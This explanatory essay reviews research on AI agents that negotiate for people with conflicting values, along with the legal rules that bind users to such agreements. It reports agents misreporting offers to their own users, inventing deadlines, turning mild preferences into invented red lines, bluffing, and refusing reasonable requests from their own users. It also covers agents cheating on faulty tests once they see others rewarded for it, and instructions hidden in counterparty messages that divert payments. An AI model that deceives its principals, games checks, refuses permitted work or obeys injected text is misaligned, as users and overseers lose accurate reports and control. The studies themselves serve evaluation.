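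The program evaluates one action at a time, so it can approve ten small recordings that together amount to surveillance. It also misses any concern that its list of values leaves out. The researchers suggest that a language model could identify which facts and values matter in a situation, so that nobody would have to list every argument in advance. That would save a lot of work, but the objections considered would then depend on the model.

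### Who decides between the arguments

Every method so far depends on a choice that it takes as given. Serramia and colleagues assume a list of candidate norms and a known value system. The four-stage Jiminy takes a ranking of stakeholders as input, and Liao and colleagues say only that the source of this ranking will vary with the field.

In 2019 Liao and colleagues expected the authorities that certify a device to supply the ranking of values, and thought users could set it themselves where little harm was possible. This division is sensible for a smoke alarm, but it doesn't help Ruth and Daniel, who are both users and rank privacy and safety in opposite orders. Liao and colleagues also suggested adding a layer of argument about the ranking itself, but Ruth and Daniel would probably disagree there too, and the advisor would need another ranking to decide between them.

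The flatmates could instead agree on priorities before they know which disputes will arise. Ruth might accept that safety comes first when there is evidence of immediate danger, and Daniel might accept that privacy comes first otherwise. The Jiminy rules for grave danger have this form. Priorities that depend on the situation are easier to accept than a general ranking, because each person gets their way in some situations. The flatmates can still argue about whether a stolen bicycle is evidence of immediate danger.

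Liao and colleagues point out that a stakeholder who writes rules last can read everyone else's first and tailor their own to win. The agents in the flat could avoid this by submitting their rules at the same time, without seeing one another's.

Almost nothing is known about whether people would accept the outcomes. Several hundred participants judged the results of the systems that recommend audiences for photographs, but Liao and colleagues illustrate Jiminy with invented cases, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues present a single worked example. Serramia and colleagues used real survey answers but didn't ask any Swedes or Albanians what they thought of the recommended laws. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cite research in which people put more trust in humans and social robots that reasoned in a contractualist way than in those that added up benefits or followed fixed duties. That supports the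 general approach, but it doesn't show that someone whose objection lost by 2 to 3 would think the decision fair.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People don't need the same values to support the same norm. Ruth may want the consent norm because she thinks being watched at home is degrading, and Daniel because he doesn't trust the company that stores the footage. The political philosopher John Rawls called it an overlapping consensus when people with different moral or religious outlooks endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the idea applies to a household too.

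This approach also suits software. Jiminy requires each stakeholder's rules but not the moral theory behind them, so a religious user and a utilitarian manufacturer can supply the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. Their agents can look for norms that both value systems support, which is much easier than computing a single value system for both.

The difficulty comes with cases nobody foresaw. Suppose Daniel finds a camera that shows a live picture on his phone and stores nothing. His reasons for the consent norm no longer apply, because there is no footage for a company to misuse, but Ruth's reasons apply as strongly as before. The flatmates agreed on the wording but would now apply it differently. If their agents had recorded each person's reasons along with the norm, they could have noticed this in advance and asked whether a live picture counts as recording.

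Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that people keep only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Daniel might accept the consent norm only because he expects the landlord to side with Ruth, in which case he would want to drop it if a new landlord liked cameras. His past compliance wouldn't show this, since he would have obeyed the norm whatever his reason for accepting it. His agent could find out by asking him whether he would still support the norm if he were sure of getting his way without it.

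## Language models negotiating from opposed values

An agent that asks Daniel such questions will probably be a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that replies in ordinary language. Two language models can also negotiate in ordinary language, without a fixed list of options or a formula for choosing among them.

### From weights to instructions

Ruth can write to a language model, instead of giving it weights, that she hates being filmed at home but would accept something modest after the bicycle theft. This avoids the problem of units and lets her include reasons and exceptions that a number can't express. But she hasn't specified how much safety would make up for a given loss of privacy, so the model has to settle that during the talks.

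The language models can also invent options beyond the four cameras listed in advance. They might think of a sensor that sounds an alarm when the front door opens and takes no pictures, which could suit both flatmates better than any camera. But they might also agree on a device that doesn't exist.

In the earlier methods, a formula links an agent's concessions to its user's values, and anyone can check the formula by reading the program. A language model generates its next message from text that includes the user's instructions. These instructions make some replies more likely, but nothing in the protocol ensures that they control what the model concedes.

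Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that this gap matters when models bargain over several issues at once. The models worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately but didn't reliably use them to get more of what mattered to their own side. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each issue. If Daniel's agent opens by demanding all-day recording, Ruth may end up with more recording than her instructions justify.

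### Training two copies of a model to agree

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tried to improve such talks by training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model with public weights. Another model wrote 1,100 dilemmas for it, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. That second model also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, which are instructions about what to care about. In one pair, the first agent must always choose the cheapest option and the second must pay for the best.

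The training repeats these steps:

1. Two copies of the model receive a dilemma and opposed personas. One copy learns, and the other is a frozen copy of the current version.
2. The copies take turns to propose solutions. Their instructions are to serve their own persona, take account of the other's, and advance a goal called Collective Agency.
3. After each turn, in which both copies speak, the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. The talks end when they have, or after seven turns.
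4. The learning copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. Talks without an agreement score 0.

The program runs eight negotiations for each dilemma and pair of personas, and compares every score *r* with the others:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

It then makes messages from negotiations with a positive advantage more likely and messages from those with a negative advantage less likely. The score rates the write-up, but the training adjusts only the messages that led to it, because the researchers wanted to improve the model's negotiating rather than its summary writing.

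During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compare resolutions of 100 new dilemmas. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. In the remaining comparisons, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's resolution to the original model's 63.0% of the time, and to that of a model trained towards Collective Agency without negotiating 72.8% of the time. The models chose their words with some randomness in these runs. In runs without it, the figures were 57.1% and 67.7%.

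### What the agreements cost each side

These results don't show that either copy represented its side well, because nobody measured how well the resolutions served each persona. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. Speed also appears to be a poor guide to quality in their experiments, since the model trained without negotiation and the negotiating model needed almost the same number of turns on average (1.67 and 1.64), but GPT-5.2 clearly preferred the negotiating model's resolutions.

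Scoring failed negotiations as zero could teach a model to give in early. Suppose seven of the eight negotiations score 4 and the last one fails. The failed one is more than two standard deviations below the mean, while the others are less than half a standard deviation above it. The program then strongly discourages whatever the learning copy said in the failed talks, even if it was right to refuse. If Ruth's fallback is no camera and Daniel offers only cameras, her agent should refuse, but this training would penalize it every time. GPT-4o-mini had instructions not to count a grudging surrender as agreement, but a model can learn to give in without sounding reluctant. Only about 3% of the training negotiations failed, so the effect may be small, but the researchers didn't test for it.

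The researchers also chose the goal that earned the reward, Collective Agency, which they define as the joint expansion of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Neither Ruth nor Daniel asked for this, and an agent trained on it might undervalue an agreement to leave the flat as it is. The scores are also questionable. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 gave the same score to only 28 of 100 resolutions, although GPT-5.2 matched its own earlier score on 91. The researchers answer that training only needs the resolutions to be ranked correctly, and that GPT-5.2's average did rise with GPT-4o-mini's scores. But GPT-4o-mini gave 80 of the 100 resolutions a 4 or a 5, and GPT-5.2's averages for those two groups were close, at 3.42 and 3.58.

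The comparison with the model trained without negotiation doesn't isolate the effect of negotiating either. That model was trained on open-ended tasks, such as planning a family holiday, and graded its own answers. The test dilemmas were much more like the negotiating model's training tasks.

Some of the personas hardly express values. One pair disagrees about whether to present the answer as a business memo or a friendly conversation. The pair that disagreed about perfect order versus an element of randomness reached agreement least often, in 82.5% of negotiations. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest using real opponents' positions in future, which would be a much better test of whether the method could help Ruth and Daniel.

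### The therapist's dilemma

In one test dilemma, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. Reporting the client would breach confidentiality and end the therapist's career, but staying silent would leave an innocent person in jail. One copy of the model has a persona that honours confidentiality, and the other has one that pursues justice for the innocent.

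The copy defending confidentiality first suggests looking into anonymous reporting to the authorities. The copy defending justice replies that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. Each has offered roughly what the other side might have asked for. They settle on the voluntary confession, which, according to the write-up, "ensures the innocent person is exonerated" while keeping the client's trust.

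The agreement doesn't ensure this, because the client may refuse. The dilemma is hard only if the client does refuse, and the agreement doesn't specify what the therapist should do then. If the therapist stays silent, the agent for justice has conceded everything. The agents reached agreement by assuming that the client won't refuse, when they were divided over what to do after a refusal. Ruth's and Daniel's agents could do the same by agreeing that Ruth will grow comfortable with the camera.

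GPT-5.2 still preferred this resolution to the original model's, which proposed an anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary. It reasonably objected that anonymity would make the confession less useful in court. But it also criticised the original model for promising too much by "ensuring" exoneration. The resolution it preferred makes the same promise, which a person acting for the prisoner would probably have noticed.

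### Dividing a hospital's resources

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents distribute intensive-care beds, ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight invented patients. One agent received passages from a philosopher as ethical guidance, such as Mill for utilitarianism or Rawls for priority to the worst off. Its opponent either had no ethical guidance or had orders to favour patients by race, sex, age, wealth and citizenship. The agents debated for three rounds, and each then submitted a final allocation. There were 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 groups of patients, six ethical frameworks and two kinds of opponent.

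The researchers scored each allocation by the share of each patient's needs it met. For five of the frameworks, the table shows the average score of the worst-off patient, the measure they associate with Rawls.

| Framework of the guided agent | Guided agent, against unguided | Unguided agent | Guided agent, against biased | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
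| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the disadvantaged) | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The guided agent did better than its opponent in every row, so the guidance seems to have had some effect. But the guidance didn't reliably steer the agent towards the value it described. Against an unguided opponent, the agent guided by Rawls came fourth out of five on the Rawlsian measure. The utilitarian agent came third on the utilitarian measure, which weights met needs by the patient's chance of survival. The scoring is also crude. Any amount above zero counts as meeting a need, so an agent could score well by giving everyone a token dose.

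The averages that Chaki and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that fairness emerges from the debate. They base this conclusion on a joint final allocation that they say can meet standards neither agent would have reached alone, but they score the two agents' final allocations separately and give no score for a joint one. When the opponent was biased, the two allocations remained so far apart that a hospital would still have had to choose between them.

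The debate that the researchers describe most fully made the plan worse. A utilitarian agent began with a feasible plan in which the worst-off patient had half of their needs met. By the third round, that share had fallen to a quarter, and the two agents were allocating 50 and 53 units of a medicine when the hospital had only 45. The researchers present this as a negative example. In another debate, a biased agent first gave four patients nothing and later allowed some of them a little medicine and nursing. The researchers call the benefit of the guided agent "damage containment", which fits the evidence better than emergent fairness does.

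Chaki and colleagues' claim that debate "sidesteps" Arrow's theorem through compromise is weaker still. A debate that turns individual rankings into a group ranking must also violate one of Arrow's conditions, and they don't show which. They also blame the theorem for the agents' failure to agree fully, but the theorem doesn't stop two parties from agreeing on how to divide something. A simpler explanation is that they had ordered one agent to discriminate.

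### Keeping to instructions under pressure

Other experiments put an agent under pressure from the party it bargains with. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in simulated disputes over refunds, deposits, sales and similar matters. Each agent knew the worst terms its user would accept, which terms it had to ask about first, and some private facts. The other side followed a fixed script and used one of seven tactics, such as false deadlines or a very low opening offer. An agent succeeded if it broke no duty to its user and either got a deal within its limits or, where no such deal was possible, walked away.

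The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of cases, while a simple program that followed written rules succeeded in 92%. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one duty. Most models revealed the user's limit more often than they broke it, and revealing it can cost the user money even when the limit holds. In one case, a company offered a credit of $140, the agent replied that its client would take nothing below $145, and the deal closed at $145.

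Pressure explains only part of this, since the average success rate was 38% even when the other side was cooperative. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference. The most harmful tactic was hiding an instruction to the agent in a message, such as a fake compliance check that demanded a passport number. It lowered success by 12 percentage points, and some models obeyed such instructions more than half the time. Liu tested models of up to 120 billion parameters with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

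Liu tried reminding one model of its duties, which didn't clearly help. A separate program blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the agent from giving away secrets. Ruth's red line would probably be safer in such a program than in her instructions. But somebody would then have to do the work that plain language was supposed to save, defining the red line precisely enough for the program to check.

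An agent can also fail by being too guarded. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in talks where the other side probes for secrets and presses for concessions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, but three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own user, such as summarising the user's own notes. An agent that refuses everything never gives in, so a test that counted only concessions would rate it as perfectly loyal. The remedies tested in the paper reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, a company that offers an agent of this kind, though the results are not favourable to such agents.

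These tests concern limits, permissions and secrets. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studies values themselves, in simulated conversations without bargaining. By the strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o moved away from their early positions. But that measure starts from a character's first two conversations, so it can't detect a value that the model misrepresented from the outset. The models had particular trouble with moderate characters. A model might, for example, portray Ruth, who dislikes cameras but also wants to be safe, as simply opposed to cameras.

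### Bluffing and deception

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over groceries such as rice and tuna. Each agent had a limit price, and in some runs only one of them knew both limits. Another model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. All five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They seldom lied outright but often said misleading things, such as calling an inflated price fair.

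Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will get most of the gain, but in these negotiations the less-informed side usually did better. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, for example, buyers played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the gain. The researchers think that the informed agents moved towards the high demands that their opponents made without knowing both limits.

Training for profit made models tougher and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model only for its share of the gain, and its honesty fell by 0.35 points when it played the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it played the seller. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the buyer could afford. When the researchers trained both sides together, the two sides reached fewer deals than before. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had rewarded agreement and got more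 agreements. A designer's choice of reward can therefore make an agent too soft or too ruthless for its user.

Two other studies tested whether deception helps agents negotiate. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts deceived by default, and explicit permission to deceive made them do it more but did not win them more bids. *PieArena* (2026) found a small advantage in deals over several issues. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3 percentage points more of the gain. This is a correlation, and one extra lie per message is a large difference for such a small advantage.

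Keeping the user involved can make agents behave worse. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations by eight models, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average, but roughly doubled the rate at which agents misled or wrongly pressured the other side. In 14.3% of games with a user, agents mistreated the user too, for example by reporting an offer of $48 as $52 or by inventing a deadline. This behaviour persisted when the user sent only neutral stock messages, although the gain in payout disappeared. If Ruth's agent has misreported an offer, her approval of the deal is weak evidence that she would accept its actual terms.

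Pan and colleagues also describe a tactic they call preference hardening, in which an agent presents a mild preference as an absolute limit. This amounts to inventing a red line, except that the user did not tell the agent to do it.

### Whether a model has a steady view to begin with

All this assumes that a model can apply a value consistently, which Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) doubt in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They argue that one should check whether a model's decisions follow any steady policy before asking whether it follows the right values, and they propose four conditions that apply whatever the values are.

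| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording a situation doesn't change the decision |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, decisions shift in one direction or stay the same |
| Decisiveness | The same situation doesn't get opposite decisions from one run to the next |
| Pareto viability | The model doesn't choose an option when everybody involved prefers another that is allowed |

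Decisiveness is measured as 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels of stakes, where *p* is how often the model takes a given action. A model that takes the action half the time scores 0, and one that takes it 90% of the time scores 0.64.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three situations. In the first, an agent detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In the second, it can sell a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it has to decide how openly to answer a question about data. They wrote each situation in five wordings with five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times. They also added versions in which everyone wanted the same outcome.

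No model met all four conditions in all three situations. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by up to 99 percentage points, and for seven of the other eight models the largest change was at least 55 points. Doing well in one situation didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 overall for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the question about data. The researchers conclude that alignment can't currently apply to such agents in any meaningful way.

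That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The models did well on monotonicity, with only five of 27 scores below 0.9. Claude Sonnet recommended the costlier plan 96% of the time when the added fee was insignificant and 2% of the time when the fee took half the customer's pension, so it seems to respond to how much the customer would lose. Three scripted choices are also a small sample, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge. People's answers to moral questions change with the wording too, and few would conclude that people have no values to respect.

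The conditions are also open to dispute. Both choices in the main test were meant to be defensible, so a model that varies between them may have no reason to prefer either. A model can also score perfectly on the first three conditions by always doing the same thing. Libert and colleagues accept that training for high scores might produce models that follow rules rigidly, and recommend using the conditions only for evaluation.

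Even so, instability of this size is a serious problem in a negotiation, because the other side writes the proposals. Daniel's agent could keep describing the same camera in different ways until Ruth's agent says yes. Libert and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they reworded whole situations rather than an opponent's messages. Ruth's agent could protect her by rewording each proposal several ways before it answers, and asking her whenever its answers to those versions differ. If they differ as often as the experiment suggests, it may have to ask her so often that talking to Daniel herself would be quicker.

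## Whether people are well represented and accept the result

An agent saves its user the most time if it never checks back with them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of such agents in December 2025. The company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees for a week-long second-hand market in their own belongings and gave each of them $100 to spend. The language model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform. Nobody could step in or approve a deal.

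The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another arranged for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, and one of the agents involved made up a story about moving into a new home.

### Weaker agents that their users didn't notice

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey about all four.

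| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

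The price differences matter because the median item sold for only $12. In one case, Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between being represented by Opus and by Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale that ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's bundle of deals and 11 preferred Haiku's.

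These answers are weaker evidence than they look. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's poor sales and poor purchases would pull the average in opposite directions and could cancel out. A split of 17 to 11 could also easily have happened by chance. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Some people may also have had good reasons to prefer Haiku's bundle. For example, they might rather pay $2 too much for a book they wanted than get a bargain on a lamp they didn't want.

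Still, the participants could compare all four results, which people normally can't do. Ruth would see only one. The front-door camera is worth 6.6 points to her, and the camera that records when the residents are out is worth 6.2. If there is no deal, the landlord decides, and that choice is worth 3.4. If her agent presents only the second camera, she will sensibly accept it over the landlord's choice. Her acceptance is good evidence that she prefers the deal to no deal, but weak evidence that her agent served her well.

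Economists call this kind of difficulty a principal-agent problem. LaCroix (2026) applies it to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. People often can't see whether an agent's actions served them, or judge its abilities before they rely on it. LaCroix stresses that this lack of information can cause harm even when the agent's goals match the user's. Project Deal fits this description, since nobody had told the Haiku agents to favour the other side.

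Participants also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for it did not save a measurable amount. This may not hold elsewhere, since a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, cited by Anthropic, found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

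The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues for small sums, and newer models have since replaced the two they used. They also disagreed about prices rather than morals. Anthropic could detect the disadvantage by comparing prices, but Ruth would have no similar measure for judging whether her agent had given up too much privacy. She might, though, examine a deal about her privacy more closely than one about a second-hand bike.

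### Agents that take the first offer

A weak agent may also be easier to mislead. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents for invented customers dealt with agents for invented restaurants and contractors. An order satisfied a customer only if it included everything they had asked for. The customer's gain was the value of a complete order, set at twice its average price, minus the price paid.

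When each agent received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results led to worse choices. Going from 3 to 100 search results cut the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. If Ruth's agent did the same, Daniel's agent could gain an advantage just by sending its offer first.

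Some of the simulated businesses invented awards, spread rumours about competitors' hygiene or hid instructions to the agents in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Bansal and colleagues attribute such losses to the agents' mistakes, not to any conflict between the agents' goals and the customers'.

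### Asking the user before committing

The most direct safeguard is to have the user approve a deal before it becomes final. Anthropic's experiment left this step out, and Anthropic says the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should use agents in practice. Approval would have taken participants little time. Each of the 186 deals had two parties, so there would have been 372 requests, or five to six per person. The man who already had a snowboard would surely have turned down a second one. But the owner of the bike might well have approved a sale for $38, because the $65 offer was made only in another copy of the market.

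Approval is therefore better at catching a wrong purchase than a poor bargain. It also works only if the user gets an accurate report of the deal. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents sometimes misreported offers to their own users, so Ruth should be able to read the other side's message as well as her agent's summary.

Approving agreements takes more of people's time when agents settle many small matters. If Ruth gets dozens of requests a day, she will probably stop reading them. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people in control of high-stakes transactions and giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. In a shared flat, price is a poor measure of the stakes, since a £20 camera in the living room needs Ruth's approval more than a £200 repair to the washing machine.

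### Explanations and limits on authority

An explanation would help Ruth decide what to approve. Her agent could tell her that the proposed camera scores 6 for privacy and 7 for safety, that the landlord would probably choose something worse on both, and that Daniel's agent refused the front-door camera. She might then notice that the agent has misjudged her priorities, or tell it to try again. Reviewing each deal this way would take her a minute or two.

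The people who judged recommendations for sharing photographs were more satisfied when they received reasons. But in Project Deal, people's satisfaction didn't reveal which agents were weaker, so greater satisfaction can't show that an explanation helps people spot a bad deal. The explanation may also be false. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which language models' written reasoning left out the causes of their behaviour.

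A second negotiation would check the first without relying on the agent's own account. Anthropic could detect Haiku's disadvantage only because it had several copies of the market. A provider could similarly give Ruth's instructions to a different model, let it negotiate with a copy of Daniel's agent, and alert Ruth if the results differed widely. This would use computing time instead of her attention, but Daniel would have to agree to it, and each extra negotiation could reveal more about him.

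Ruth can also limit what her agent may accept without asking her. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes how providers of shopping agents use confirmation prompts, spending limits and protocols for informing the other side of the limits of an agent's authority. It gives no figures for how well these measures work. Some evidence comes from Liu's simulated disputes, where a separate program blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements.

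Telling the other side a user's spending limit can cost the user money, as it did in one of those disputes. A limit on what the agreement may allow, such as no indoor recording without Ruth's approval, reveals less about what she would pay.

### Leaving an agreement when values change

An agreement that suits someone when they approve it may not suit them months later. Autili and colleagues argue that designers can't settle people's ethical preferences in advance, and should instead specify how a system will learn about changes and respond to them. For example, how much an environmental monitoring drone is allowed to disturb wildlife could depend on the season and on what local people currently think. They support their case for renegotiation with arguments rather than experiments.

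If Ruth could withdraw at any moment, Daniel would have little reason to give up anything, such as by swapping bedrooms, in return for her consent to the camera. The agents could agree at the outset on a review date, a notice period, and who bears the cost if the camera comes down. They also need to decide what happens if the review ends without agreement, because Daniel has the stronger position if the deal continues by default and Ruth does if it lapses.

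Ruth could also claim that her values had changed when only her bargaining position had, for example because a new landlord dislikes cameras. Daniel's agent couldn't easily tell the difference. A right to leave for any reason, after a month's notice and a fixed payment, would be easier to apply than one that requires her values to have changed. But Ruth must be able to afford the payment.

### When agents stop keeping their word

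Suppose the flatmates agree that the camera will be switched off at six each evening. Ruth's agent can check this in the camera's log. If Daniel keeps recording, her agent can lower its estimate of his reliability for future deals or claim a deposit he has paid. But if her agent checks only the camera's schedule, Daniel's agent can turn recording back on without changing the schedule.

Vaid studied how agents behave when they can see others exploit such a gap. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents each received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. Many agents could read a shared record of other agents' code, which usually showed whether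 an automatic check had accepted each submission.

| What an agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Other agents' honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
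| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from different experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little. The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no work carried a label. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when working alone after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that had an empty record and hadn't read this. A cheat also shows agents a method that works, which could explain why many copied one that the system had rejected.

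This is a problem for reputation systems, which rely on sharing information about broken agreements. If every agent in Ruth's building can read how Daniel's agent got round the six o'clock rule, some may copy it. A record could name the offender and the broken promise but leave out the method. Vaid hasn't tested this, but proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. Vaid also recommends hidden tests before the system accepts any work. In the flat, Ruth's agent could check at random times whether the camera is recording.

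Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. They also need to reach somebody who can act. The technology site tbreak reports on another 2026 experiment, in which agents found a way to fool the program that graded their mathematical proofs. The trick helped them clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

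Cheating may also carry over from one agreement to the next. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. Restarting an agent between agreements might therefore reduce cheating, though Ruth's agent would first have to save what it had learned about her.

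It is uncertain how far these results apply to agreements between people's agents. Vaid's agents were programming, not negotiating for users with conflicting interests. Honest code could never pass the visible tests, whereas it is usually possible to keep a promise to switch off a camera. The reported penalty also fell on another agent, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond if its own user stood to lose a deposit. Results also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

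Because models differ so much, Daniel's past record may be of little use in predicting how his next assistant will behave. But if reputation belonged only to the assistant, he could erase a bad record by switching to a new assistant. Trust records should probably track both the person and the model.

### Who is bound and who answers for a bad agreement

The law generally holds people to the agreements their software agents make. For example, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* lets electronic agents form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, 49 American states have adopted the model statute on electronic transactions, which probably binds people to the purchases their agents make. In *Artificial acceptance*, the law firm Cripps takes the view that the same is true for consumers in the United Kingdom, partly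 because a merchant can't know whether a customer is using AI.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach. In states that enact it, a court cannot reject a contract solely because no human reviewed it. A court could still reject the contract for other reasons, for example because two flatmates never meant a household arrangement to be legally binding.

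Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's output. If they haven't, the law attributes it to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for contracts between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

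Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a fault leads Ruth's agent to accept a camera in her bedroom. Daniel knows how she feels about being filmed, so she would have a good case. Her case would be much weaker if her agent had just bargained badly, because that is a foreseeable result of using a weak agent.

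American law also allows people to cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that a contract can't take this right away. But a customer who had the opportunity and didn't use it has arguably accepted the transaction as final. A confirmation button can therefore protect the company and hurt the user. Project Deal is a reason for courts to be cautious here, because someone may press the button with no way of knowing that the deal is poor.

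Someone bound by an agreement may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL treats software as a tool without a will or legal personality, so the agent can't owe Ruth compensation. The Model Law leaves any claim against a provider to other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that courts may refuse to enforce terms that make users responsible for everything, and notes a growing debate over whether providers should owe users the duties that human agents owe their clients. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains that traditional agency law gives the client the right to control the agent. Ruth has that control only if she can set her agent's limits and stop it in time.

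To win such a claim, Ruth would probably need records of the offers her agent received and refused. Providers can keep logs of what an agent did and why, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that these logs can also help a company show that the user authorised the agent. Ruth would need access to the full log, not only the parts the company chooses to produce.

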